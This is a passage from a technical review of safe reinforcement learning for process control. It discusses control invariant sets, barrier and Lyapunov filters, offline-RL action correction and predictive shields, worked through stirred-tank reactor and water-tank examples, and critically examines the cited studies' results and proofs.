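Model errors shift the bound. Suppose fouling has reduced heat transfer on the PC-Gym reactor by 10%, the filter still uses the old value, and the policy keeps outputting a coolant temperature of 302 K. With $\alpha = 1$, the reactor settles at about 334 K, 7 K above its limit. With $\alpha = 5$, the excess is only about 1.2 K because the filter reacts more strongly to each kelvin above the limit. However, a larger $\alpha$ also makes the filter intervene later.

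The reaction rate in the bound depends on the concentration of A, which plants often do not measure. At 350 K, an estimate that is 0.05 mol/L too low makes the bound 5 K too high, and the reactor heats up 10 K a minute faster than the filter should allow. A careful engineer would calculate the bound with the highest plausible concentration and feed temperature and the lowest plausible heat transfer, but the reactor would then run cooler than necessary most of the time.

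### Computing the true safe set

A control invariant set solves the problem of limited cooling directly, because from every state in it, some available action keeps the reactor inside the set. A robust control invariant set has the same property for every disturbance within stated bounds.

Bo and colleagues used a graph-based algorithm to compute the largest such set for their reactor. These algorithms divide the permitted range of states into small cells and work out which cells each action can reach. They delete every cell from which all actions lead outside, then check again, because the deletions may have left other cells with no action that stays inside. The cells that remain when the deletions stop form the invariant set.

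For this reactor, the set covers every temperature from 345 K to 355 K but only a middle band of concentrations. Above the band, even the coldest coolant cannot prevent overheating. Below it, there is too little A to keep the reaction going, and even the warmest coolant cannot keep the reactor above 345 K. The set is a polygon, so checking whether a state is in it means testing a few linear inequalities.

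### Training inside the set

Bo, Yin and Liu (2023) note in *Control Invariant Set Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* that most earlier work combining invariant sets with reinforcement learning was in robotics. They present a two-stage method. The offline stage trains a policy on a model of the reactor and uses the control invariant set in three ways.

- The reward is 10,000 when the next state is in the set and −1,000 when it is outside.
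- Every episode starts at a random state in the set, so training does not begin from states that are already lost.
- When an action takes the reactor out of the set, the program gives the penalty and puts the reactor back in its previous state, where the policy can try again.

This last step, the state reset, returns the simulated reactor to its previous state and penalizes the controller whenever an action would take the reactor outside the allowed set. It is possible only in a simulator, because a real reactor's last step cannot be undone.

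Bo and colleagues trained 20 policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. Each had 10,000 episodes of 200 steps. With 6 seconds to a step, that is about 139 days of reactor operation. They then tested each policy from 10,000 starting states without any filter, and counted an episode as a failure if the reactor left the set. For comparison, they trained other policies in the same way with the plain limits on temperature and concentration in place of the set. The average failure rates were:

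| Policies trained with | 10,000 episodes | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invariant set | 8.42% | 8.30% | 6.55% | 5.52% | 4.84% |
| The plain limits | 34.30% | 25.84% | 19.83% | 16.56% | 14.58% |

Policies trained with the set did better after 10,000 episodes than policies trained without it did after 50,000. The resets probably explain part of this. Without the set, the program returns the reactor to its previous state only when it crosses a plain limit, and by then every action from that state may cross the limit again. The policy would then collect penalties for the rest of the episode whatever it did, and learn nothing useful from them.

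Individual policies varied widely around these averages. Among the 20 policies trained with the set for 10,000 episodes, the best failed in 2 of its 10,000 test episodes and the worst in 1,390, though the training settings were the same. Bo and colleagues do not separate runaways from failures in which the reactor became too cold, which lowers production.

### Correcting actions online

None of these policies is safe enough to run alone, so the online stage adds a filter, which Bo and colleagues call the Safety Supervisor. At each step, the supervisor uses the model to predict where the proposed action would take the reactor. If the predicted state is in the set, the supervisor applies the action. If not, it gives the policy the penalty, updates it and requests another action from the same state. The reactor never receives the rejected action. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the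 supervisor takes a safe action from a backup table. Engineers can fill this table using another controller, random search or the calculation of the set.

Bo and colleagues tested the supervisor with one of their more typical policies, which had failed in 7.91% of episodes on its own. With the supervisor, the reactor stayed in the set in all 10,000 episodes. The corrections also improved the policy, and the retrained version failed in only 0.02% of episodes without the supervisor.

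The perfect record is unsurprising because the supervisor had an exact model of the simulated reactor. Bo and colleagues also prove that the reactor never leaves the set, but the proof assumes the policy has unlimited attempts to find a safe action at each step. In a plant it has only a few seconds, so in practice the guarantee depends on the backup table having a safe action for every state where the policy fails to find one.

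### Disturbances in the feed

In further tests, the feed's concentration varied by up to 0.1 mol/L and its temperature by up to 2 K. Bo and colleagues computed the robust invariant set for these disturbances. It is smaller than the set without disturbances but has a similar shape. For each proposed action, the supervisor now solves an optimisation problem to find the disturbance that would push the reactor furthest towards or past the edge of the set. It approves the action only if the reactor would stay inside under that disturbance.

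With this check, the reactor again stayed in the set in all 10,000 episodes. When the supervisor ignored disturbances in its predictions, 28 episodes failed. This rate is low for a filter with an incomplete model, but the test drew disturbances at random from their range, so the worst combinations were rare. A feed that stays 2 K too warm for an hour would be a harder test.

Each worst-case check took 0.2 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. Each policy update needed ten checks, which left time for two updates in each 6-second interval.

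The guarantee covers only the disturbances included in the calculation. The jump in feed temperature from 350 K to 375 K, which upset the PC-Gym policy, is more than ten times larger than the ±2 K that Bo and colleagues allowed for. Engineers could include it, but the robust set would shrink and might disappear. If it disappeared, they would know before start-up that no controller can hold these limits with this cooling system.

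### Sets for larger plants

The reactor has two state variables, and computing the set becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. If the algorithm divides each variable into 100 intervals, two variables give 10,000 cells and ten variables give $10^{20}$. A distillation column model with one composition per tray can have dozens of variables. The method of Bo and colleagues works with any control invariant set, not just the largest, but a smaller set restricts the policy more.

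Linear models are much easier. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, turn any convex invariant set of a linear system into a barrier function. They measure how much the set would have to shrink or grow for its edge to pass through the current state. If the scaling factor is $\gamma$, then $h = 1 - \gamma$, which is 1 at the centre of the set and 0 at its edge. From each state $x_k$ to the next, the filter then requires

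$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-s)\,h(x_k)$$

With $s = 1$, the filter intervenes only when the next state would leave the set, as Bo and colleagues' supervisor does. With $s = 0.1$, the margin may shrink by at most 10% per step, so the filter intervenes earlier and more gently. The method can also return the process to the set after it has left, if it is still inside a larger robust set.

Wabersich and colleagues ran the filter on an electric motor drive that needs a new action every 150 microseconds, and the slowest calculation took 28 microseconds. The filter would therefore be fast enough for a reactor, but its linear model would be an obstacle. Near 350 K the reaction rate rises by about 7% per kelvin, so a linear model is accurate only close to one operating point, and the filter would have to treat the model's error elsewhere as a disturbance.

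Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid computing the full set by using only a small region known to be safe and a backup policy that steers towards it. A state counts as safe if a simulation of the backup policy starting from it reaches the region within a fixed time without crossing a limit. On the reactor, if only the upper temperature limit mattered, the backup could be full cooling and the region could surround the cold, stable state at about 308 K. The calculation in which the reactor passed 355 K in 11 seconds is this kind of check.

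A better backup policy makes more states count as safe, so Yun and colleagues train one with reinforcement learning before they train the main policy. The method keeps actions within their limits and needs no special treatment for delays such as the lag of a cooling jacket. They report no violations on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. Their guarantee assumes a known model without disturbances, an assumption that is more realistic for a drone than for a reactor whose heat transfer changes as it fouls.

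### The cost in production

Bo and colleagues' results suggest that a policy can be more cautious than the invariant set requires, although filters and invariant sets have the reputation for making operation too cautious. They trained one policy to increase conversion while staying in the robust set. Over 500 episodes, its average economic score was about 2% higher than that of a policy trained only to stay in the set. A steady state at 354.98 K, with 0.41 mol/L of A, would have scored about 20% higher than the first policy.

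That steady state lies in the set computed without disturbances, but only 0.02 K below the temperature limit, so the robust set may well exclude it. The policies settled far from that steady state, which Bo and colleagues attribute to the reward making the area near the boundary look risky. The policy with an extra reward for staying between 348 K and 352 K even scored slightly higher than the purely economic one, which suggests that training had not found the best policy the set allowed.

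### Resting points and hidden instability

A filter can keep the process within every limit and still make control worse. A policy that is stable alone may not be stable with the filter, because the two together form a new controller. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible results: the process can settle at the wrong point, cycle endlessly or drift without bound.

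With coolant at 300 K, the textbook reactor has a steady state at 350 K, where it converts half of A, and an undesired one at about 324.5 K, where it converts only 12%. If a filter cools the reactor hard to prevent an overshoot and the policy then returns the coolant to its usual 300 K, the reactor can stay at the colder steady state. A filter that enforces only an upper temperature limit would not correct this. The colder reactor also contains far more unreacted A, enough to heat its contents by more than 180 K if it all reacted.

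Chen and colleagues reduce such problems by tuning the controller and filter together. They simulate the combined system from many starting points and adjust both to bring the system closer to the target. In their obstacle-avoidance tests, this removed some unwanted resting points. The method covers linear systems with linear controllers, so it does not yet apply to a neural network policy on a reactor.

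Hidden instability is more dangerous because the protected variable looks normal. Choi and colleagues demonstrate it on a linear system with three state variables. The filter keeps one of them non-negative, and the original controller stabilises all three. Once the filter has taken hold, the remaining variable $\eta$ approximately follows

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = a\,\eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu, \qquad \mu \ge 0$$

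where $\mu$ measures how far the action goes beyond the minimum that the filter demands. With $a = -1$, $\eta$ settles. With $a = 1$ and a positive starting value, it grows without bound, because the filter permits only pushes in the direction that makes it larger. The limit holds throughout. Choi and colleagues conclude that a designer must not use the filter in that case. With a second action available, they could stabilise the hidden variable as well, in one example by adding a Lyapunov condition to the filter.

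An engineer can check the stirred tank for this problem by working out how the concentration changes while the filter holds the temperature at its limit. At constant temperature, extra A either reacts or leaves with the product, so the concentration settles and the textbook reactor passes the check. The problem is more likely in a semi-batch reactor, because a filter that cools it also slows the reaction, and unreacted feed builds up while the temperature stays within its limit.

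Choi and colleagues assume that actions have no upper or lower bound. They note that real bounds can make a hidden variable harder to stabilise, so a reactor with limited cooling needs checks beyond their conditions.

### Training with the filter in place

Training the policy and filter together can also reduce the conflict between them. If the filter is added only after training, the policy has not been trained on its corrections and may keep proposing actions that the filter has to change. Yang and colleagues put a barrier filter into the training loop and added a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction, so the policy learns which actions the filter would have chosen.

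They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, using 1,000 random layouts. The table gives the share of successful runs with and without the filter after training.

| Training method | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

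When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had never had any protection, because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. Adding the penalty largely fixed this, but most of the benefit came from the penalty, since the policy trained with the penalty alone did nearly as well. Random disturbances to the robot's motion widened the gap between these last two policies. Without a filter, the success rate was 91.7% for the policy trained with both and 87.6% for the one trained with only the penalty.

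These figures are weaker evidence that such training makes operation less cautious. With the filter on, the two methods differed by 0.2 percentage points, which could arise by chance in 1,000 runs. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with the barrier terms, and it climbed 30 cm stairs without a filter, which a policy trained without those terms could not do. BP and Dow Chemical helped fund the research, but none of the tests involved a chemical process.

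The nearest evidence from a reactor is Bo and colleagues' policy, whose failure rate fell from 7.91% to 0.02% after training under the supervisor. Yang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the filter can be removed, because robots have noisy sensors and little time to compute each action. A reactor with a 6-second interval has plenty of time, so its engineers would have little reason to switch off the filter and accept even a 0.02% failure rate.

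## Lyapunov methods: an unstable reactor and a polymerisation reactor

A barrier filter can keep a reactor below its temperature limit and still leave it at the wrong steady state. Lyapunov functions also address convergence to the desired operating point. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which a Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at that point, positive everywhere else, and never rises while the controller runs the process. $V$ behaves like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

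### A level set inside the limit

For the textbook reactor at its unstable operating point, 350 K with half of reactant A unreacted, one simple choice is

$$V = \left(\frac{T-350}{5}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{C_A-0.5}{0.05}\right)^2$$

The states with $V \le 1$ form an ellipse, called a level set, that runs from 345 K to 355 K and from 0.45 to 0.55 mol/L. It therefore lies inside the temperature limits that Bo and colleagues used. When the reactor reaches the edge of the ellipse, a filter can enforce those limits by allowing only actions that keep $V$ from rising. The reactor then stays within the ellipse, so its temperature cannot exceed 355 K.

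At 355 K and 0.5 mol/L, the hottest point of the ellipse, this rule allows coolant up to 286.3 K. The plant can supply coolant at 285 K, so the filter has an action available, with a margin of only 1.3 K. At 354 K and 0.53 mol/L, also on the edge, the rule allows coolant up to 294 K, and the reactor may warm by about 17 K a minute. This is acceptable in continuous time because the reaction is using up A, so the state moves along the edge and the permitted warming rate falls to zero at 355 K. If the coolant temperature were held for 6 seconds at a time, the reactor would overshoot the edge, so a real filter would need a smaller ellipse or a check on the next state.

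The ellipse also rules out states that are safe. At 350 K and 0.57 mol/L, $V$ is about 2, yet full cooling would lower the temperature by 17 K a minute. The largest control invariant set has a less convenient shape but excludes less of the operating range.

If the controller must lower $V$ at every state inside the ellipse, not just at the edge, the reactor also converges to 350 K. But a falling $V$ guarantees the limit only if the reactor starts inside a level set that fits within it. For example, from 350 K and 0.6 mol/L, where $V$ is 4, the temperature could rise to almost 360 K while $V$ fell the whole time.

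Finding a suitable function is much harder for larger plants, so some researchers train a neural network to represent it. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) builds part of the definition into the network. One version is

$$V(x) = \max\big(0,\; g(x)-g(0)\big) + \varepsilon\,\lVert x\rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the distance of each variable from its target, $g$ is an ordinary network and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Whatever the network learns, $V$ is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Engineers still have to verify that some action lowers $V$ at every other state.

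The ellipse above works as a runtime filter. Other methods only penalise a rising $V$ during training, and like any reward penalty, this term no longer applies once training ends.

### The critic as a Lyapunov function

Torraca Neto and colleagues used a training term on the stirred tank. With their negative squared-error reward, the expected return is zero if the reactor stays at its setpoint and negative otherwise, so the critic already estimates something like a negative energy. For PPO, they used $L = -V(s)$ as the Lyapunov candidate, where $V(s)$ here means the critic's value estimate. For SAC, DDPG and TD3 (a DDPG variant with two critics), they used $L = -Q(s,a)$.

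Two conditions had to hold: $L$ should be positive, and it should not rise over time. For DDPG and TD3, the penalties enter the critic's loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda_{pos}\max(0,\,Q) + \lambda_{der}\max(0,\,Q_{prev}-Q)$$

These conditions are soft, so the training program can violate them to reduce the prediction error, as it can with an ordinary reward penalty. Torraca Neto and colleagues state that they aim for convergence to the operating point, not for keeping the process within safety bounds, and they did not test a hazard limit.

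Each policy ran for 20 test episodes with a starting state and setpoints different from those in training. Measurement noise was 0.1% in training, but in the tests it rose from zero in the first episode to 0.5% in the last, or about 1.7 K at 340 K. The setpoint changed after 15 minutes. Without the penalties, the PPO and SAC policies overshot and oscillated, PPO the most. With the penalties, overshoot and variability fell for all four algorithms, and the coolant temperature fluctuated less. The rewards of the SAC, PPO and DDPG policies were also higher and more consistent. According to the abstract, rewards were higher for TD3 too, but TD3 is missing from the discussion of the reward distributions.

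### What the two conditions test

The improvement is useful, but Lyapunov stability probably doesn't explain it. Every policy meets the positivity condition, even one that lets the reactor run away, because a sum of negative squared errors cannot be positive. SAC's values can be positive because it adds a bonus for random actions. The penalty on positive values therefore mostly corrects errors in the critic's value estimates.

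The condition on the trend is also weak. In a process without random disturbances, the exact value function satisfies

$$L_{k+1} - L_k = (1-\gamma)\,L_{k+1} - e_k^2$$

where $e_k^2$ is the squared error charged at step $k$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma$ close to 1, $L$ falls under almost any policy, since each step removes one error from the sum of those still to come. If the reactor is stuck 20 K from its setpoint, $L$ is constant. That meets both conditions, although the reactor never converges. A proof of convergence needs $L$ to fall strictly.

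For SAC, DDPG and TD3, the program does not apply this condition to the process. The paper defines $Q_{prev}$ as the critic's estimate for the same batch of data at the previous gradient step, or network update. Suppose the critic gives a certain state and action a value of −4, and the next update corrects it to −5. The program then adds a penalty of $\lambda_{der}$, even if the true value is −6. The term therefore penalises decreases in the critic's estimates and does not measure whether the reactor moves towards its setpoint. Torraca Neto and colleagues explain that these algorithms sample old data in random order, which makes time derivatives hard to estimate. But each stored record normally includes the next state, so the program could have compared the critic's values at the two successive states.

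The signs printed in the PPO loss contradict the text, which describes penalties on positive values and on decreases. The equation contains $\max(0, -V)$ and $\max(0, V - V_{prev})$, which penalise negative values and increases. As printed, a correct value of −5 would add five times $\lambda_{pos}$ to the loss. This may be only a typing error, but if the code has the same signs, the large improvement in PPO came from something other than the Lyapunov conditions.

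The results may have other explanations. Penalties that slow changes in the critic can steady training, and the versions with penalties had two extra settings for the automatic tuning to adjust. An experiment that computed the same penalties between successive moments of the process, over several training seeds, would show how much the Lyapunov condition contributes.

### Checking the critic while the process runs

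*Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, by Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), also uses the critic, but checks it at successive moments in the process. The critic estimates future costs, so lower values are better. At each step, the program tries to refit the critic so that its value at the current state is at least a fixed amount $\bar\nu$ lower than at the last successful check, and lies between two multiples of the squared distance from the target. The learned policy acts if the refit succeeds. Otherwise, a conventional controller known to stabilise the process takes over for that step.

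Osinenko and colleagues prove that the combination stabilises the process whenever the conventional controller does. The proof relies on the value falling by at least $\bar\nu$ each time the check succeeds. If the value starts at 100 and $\bar\nu$ is 0.5, the check can succeed at most 199 times, after which the conventional controller runs permanently. The stability guarantee therefore comes from the conventional controller, while the learned policy can improve the route to the target.

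The fallback is essential. Osinenko and colleagues point out that Lyapunov-like conditions on the critic alone do not ensure stability, because at some steps there may be no critic that satisfies them. A program that only penalises violations during training has no way to handle those steps.

Even this method does not enforce a hazard limit. If the upper multiple of the squared distance is 100 times the lower one, a state can pass the check while ten times as far from the target as the starting state. If temperature were the only variable, a reactor that started 2 K from its setpoint could pass at 20 K. To enforce a limit, an engineer would have to add a level set that fits inside that limit. The published test used a simulated mobile robot. A later version, *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025), omits the optimisation at each step and puts a similar check around a finished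 policy.

Lyapunov conditions can also guide training across several connected units. *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee* (Yao, Han and Yin, 2024) derives sufficient conditions for stability and uses them to train separate policies for the parts of a simulated plant with two reactors and a separator. The policies exchange single numbers during training and need no communication afterwards. The guarantee applies only to policies that meet the conditions, and it too concerns convergence.

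### Correcting actions on a polymerisation reactor

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* adds a runtime correction to policies trained offline, on records of past operation. Offline training needs no exploration on the plant, so it cannot break a limit there. The risk arises when the policy controls the plant and reaches states that the records barely cover.

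The researchers, from Imperial College London and Shell, simulated a one-cubic-metre stirred tank in which monomer turns into polymer and gives off heat. The controller adjusts the initiator feed and the coolant temperature every 30 minutes for 100 hours. It receives noisy measurements of temperature, monomer and polymer, but does not measure the initiator or the reactive radicals that drive the reaction. Runaway begins at about 365 K.

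The first of three tasks, the start-up, raises the polymer concentration from zero to 100 kg/m³ at 350 K. The second, "grade change down", moves the reactor to a product with 90 kg/m³ of polymer at 355 K, only 10 K below runaway. The third, "grade change up", reverses that move. For each task, the researchers recorded 100 runs under randomly tuned PI controllers and trained two kinds of policy on the records. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions. Implicit Q-learning also learns which recorded actions led to higher returns, without estimating the value of actions missing from the data.

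The correction uses another network, $\hat c(s,a)$, which predicts a cost for each action $a$ in state $s$. The cost is the sum of two setpoint errors:

$$c = |e_{polymer}| + |e_T|$$

When the policy proposes an action, the program moves it a short way down the slope of the predicted cost:

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\nabla_a \hat c(s,a)$$

Suppose the policy proposes a coolant temperature of 330 K, and the predicted cost rises by 2 for each extra kelvin. With a step size $\eta$ of 1.5, the program lowers the coolant temperature to 327 K. The program can also take a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the cost to set the size of the step.

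The network's structure makes the predicted cost convex in the action for any given state, so the correction cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. A step that is too long can still pass the minimum, and the researchers had to tune $\eta$ to avoid overshoot and instability.

The convex network predicted cost less accurately than an ordinary network. On the upward grade change, it explained 73% of the variation in cost, compared with 99% for the ordinary network, and its average error was 2.20, compared with 0.47. It still gave better control because its slopes were steadier. The two networks' slopes with respect to coolant temperature often had opposite signs, so one correction would have cooled the reactor while the other warmed it. For a reactor that can run away, this disagreement is a reason to check the direction of each correction against a heat balance.

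### Results and proof

The researchers ran each controller 100 times per task. They scaled the total rewards so that the worst PI run in the data scored 0 and the best scored 100. The table gives the averages.

| Controller | Start-up | Grade change down | Grade change up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI runs in the data | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Behaviour cloning, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
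| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction greatly improved the weak policy and barely changed the strong one. Its most relevant effect for safety was to raise the score of the worst start-up under implicit Q-learning from 72.7 to 81.1, although the average score fell slightly.

These scores measure how well the controllers follow setpoints, and the study does not count runaways or limit violations. It reports that the temperature stayed within safe bounds in all 100 runs of the grade change up with corrected behaviour cloning, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. That task also cools the reactor, and the researchers say the risk of runaway lies in the other two tasks, whose results they describe in much less detail.

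The correction has no temperature limit. With a setpoint of 355 K, a reactor at 360 K with the right amount of polymer has a cost of 5, while a reactor at 355 K with polymer 10 kg/m³ off target has a cost of 10. The correction therefore gives the lower cost to the state that is 5 K from runaway. It also assigns the same cost to being 5 K too hot as to being 5 K too cold. The reward is little help, since its runaway penalty applies only when the temperature error passes 50 degrees. If the error means setpoint minus temperature, the penalty starts at 400 K for a setpoint of 350 K, long after runaway has begun. The researchers note that an industrial cost could include limit violations, and it would have to include them to enforce a hazard limit.

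They compare the cost to a Lyapunov function because the cost is never negative and the correction lowers it. But they did not train the network as a Lyapunov function, and the program never checks that the cost falls from one state to the next. The study contains no proof that the controller keeps the process stable or within a limit. Convexity guarantees only that a small enough step lowers the predicted cost of the current action.

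Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, replaced the single corrective step with a full search for the best action on a similar start-up. The search maximises the critic's estimated return, minus one penalty for abrupt changes and another for combinations of state and action unlike those in the data. The second penalty uses a network that compresses and reconstructs each combination, where a large reconstruction error means the combination is unfamiliar. On average, this controller achieved a higher return than the best start-up in the records.

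The penalty for unfamiliar actions is useful because a critic can greatly overestimate the return of actions missing from the data, and a search for the highest estimate will tend to choose them. But if the records include runs that came close to runaway, those dangerous states count as familiar and the penalty does not discourage them. A high enough estimated return can also outweigh the penalty.

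### Combining convergence with an unsafe region

A control Lyapunov-barrier function, $W$, is meant to provide both convergence and safety. It exceeds a threshold $\rho$ everywhere in the unsafe region, and elsewhere some action can lower it. A process that starts with $W \le \rho$ then moves towards its operating point and cannot enter the unsafe region, for the same reason that the reactor could not leave the ellipse.

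A single function that covers both stability and safety does not always exist. In *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability*, Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025) consider a separate Lyapunov function and barrier function. They call the pair strictly compatible if, at every point on the boundary of the safe set, a single action can both lower the Lyapunov function and push the process inwards. Under mild conditions, such a pair exists exactly when there is one combined function whose level set is the safe set. Otherwise, every pair has some point on the boundary where no single action does both. The paper also reports that an influential 2016 definition can hold only under stringent requirements on the safe set. The theorem does not limit the actions, so a reactor with limited cooling may be unable to take the required action even when a compatible pair exists.

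*Real-time Machine Learning-Based CLBF-MPC of Nonlinear Systems* (Wu, Rincon and Christofides, 2020) builds on the 2016 work and applies it to an exothermic stirred tank. The controller uses MPC rather than a learned policy to adjust the feed concentration and the heat supplied or removed. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next, predicts the reactor's behaviour. The method adds a quadratic Lyapunov function to a barrier function that is very large inside the unsafe region.

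That region was a small ellipse, from about 36.5 K to 47.5 K above the operating temperature. The test started at 70 K above, so the controller had to steer around the ellipse. An isolated unsafe region like this creates extra points where $W$ is level, typically behind the region, and the controller needs abrupt actions to escape from them. A hazard limit on temperature is easier to handle because everything above it is unsafe, and an unbounded unsafe region creates no such points.

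To test the controller under changed conditions, Wu and colleagues raised the feed flow from 5 to 7 m³ an hour and halved the reaction's rate constant. With the original network, the reactor crossed the unsafe region. When the program retrained the network on recent data, six times in under four minutes, the reactor avoided the region and settled near the operating point. This was a single simulated run, and the printed figures imply a starting concentration of −0.28 kmol/m³. Concentrations can't be negative, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

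The crossing shows that the proof depends on the network's accuracy. The theorem covers a process without disturbances and assumes that the network's error stays below a bound that shrinks to zero at the operating point. Nobody can confirm such a bound for every state from a finite set of data, and the change in feed and kinetics pushed the error above it. Retraining restored the accuracy in time here, but the theorem does not guarantee that it always will.

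The proof weakens further when a network also represents the barrier function. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Using Statistical Machine-Learning-Based Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions* (Chen, Wu and Christofides, 2022) bounds such a network's expected error, and the paper's guarantees of safety and stability then hold only "with high probability". The expected error is an average over states like those in the data. Suppose the network misjudges one state in 1,000, and the misjudged states all lie along the edge of the unsafe region. A controller that runs near that edge because production is highest there will encounter them far more often than once in 1,000 steps.

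*Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimal Control* (Wang, 2023) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. Torraca Neto and colleagues kept an ordinary reward and penalised the critic, whereas Wang designs the objective so that the exact value function is itself a control Lyapunov-barrier function. An optimal policy for this objective would be stable and safe. Neural networks again approximate the value function, and the theory accounts for the approximation error.

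Wang trains the barrier part on data from both safe and unsafe operation, and notes that learning must start from a controller that is already stable and safe. On many plants the existing PID loops could serve as this starting controller, but the unsafe data would have to come from a simulator or from records of past incidents.

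## Predictive shields with a backup controller: chemical processes under uncertainty

Wang's method must start from a controller that is already stable and safe. A predictive shield also needs such a controller, but keeps it ready throughout operation to take over from the learned policy.

### The original shield: a water tank

Shields came to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues write the safety rule in temporal logic, which describes how events may follow one another.

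Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Two of the rules are

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{level} < 100), \qquad \mathbf{G}\big((\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open})\big)$$

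$\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and each $\mathbf{X}$ means "one second later". The second rule therefore requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more seconds.

The two rules interact because a valve that opens now will let in up to 6 litres before it can close again. The level can rise from 93 litres to 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it can reach 100, which is not, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. At low levels, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres, since up to 3 litres can leave before a closed valve can reopen.

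A program finds these thresholds by treating the problem as a game. In each turn, the environment picks any change in level that the model permits, and the controller picks a valve position. The program then computes the winning states, from which the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The winning states are a finite version of a control invariant set, with the valve's recent history included in the state.

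Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the policy. A shield placed before the policy removes unsafe actions from its options, while one placed after it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one and also works for a policy that has finished training. If training continues, the training algorithm can either penalize the unsafe proposal or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

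The proof covers only tanks that behave like the model. Any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the controller in the game, so the program is not designed to handle it. If a pressure surge raised the inflow to 2.5 litres a second, a valve that opened when the tank held 93 litres could fill it to 100.5.

This construction suits a tank whose single level is measured in whole litres and whose valve has two positions. A reactor's temperature and concentration vary continuously, so a finite model must divide them into cells, as the invariant set calculation does, and the number of cells grows just as fast. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit for computing the exact safe set on a grid at about six continuous variables.

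### One step of a predictive shield

A predictive shield avoids the grid by examining only the state that the process is in now. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, switches between the learned policy and a backup policy in this way. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It simulates the proposed action from the current state.
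2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup controller for a fixed time.
3. If the simulated process stays within every limit and ends in a region known to be safe, it applies the proposed action. Otherwise it applies the backup's action.

The textbook reactor shows why the second step matters. Suppose the only relevant limit is a maximum temperature of 355 K, the backup is full cooling with the coldest available coolant, at 285 K, and each action lasts 6 seconds. The reactor is at 350 K with 0.6 mol/L of A, and the policy proposes coolant at 305 K. After 6 seconds the reactor would be at 354.0 K, still within the limit. But even with full cooling, it would then keep warming by 11 K a minute and pass 355 K about 5 seconds later, so the shield rejects the proposal.

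If the policy proposes coolant at 300 K, the reactor reaches 352.6 K. Full cooling from there stops the rise almost at once and brings the temperature down towards the cold steady state at about 308 K, so the shield approves the proposal.

The program approves an action only after checking that the backup controller works from the state that action leads to. If it rejects the next proposed action, it can follow the backup plan it has already checked. This guarantee holds only if the starting state is safe and the model is correct.

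The program tests the backup by simulation, so the backup does not need its own proof. Bastani allows any backup policy, including one trained by reinforcement learning. An earlier method, model predictive safety certification, uses MPC as the backup. The region at the end of the simulation is harder to remove. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that all these shields need some description of the safe states in advance.

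A crude backup also makes the shield overcorrect. When the shield rejects coolant at 305 K, it switches to 285 K, although 300 K would have been safe. A barrier filter would search for the closest permitted action instead. Repeated rejections could push the reactor into the undesired cold steady state.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani et al., 2024) describes the same weakness in general terms: ordinary backup controllers ignore the task and often hinder it. Its shield plans the way back to safety that earns the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam et al., 2024) avoids the abrupt switch to a backup by blending the learned policy with a second one that has the safety constraints built in. For a reactor, an engineer would still have to check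 the blended action, because a coolant temperature between a safe value and an unsafe one can be unsafe.

### Uncertainty and the Gerold and Lucia shield

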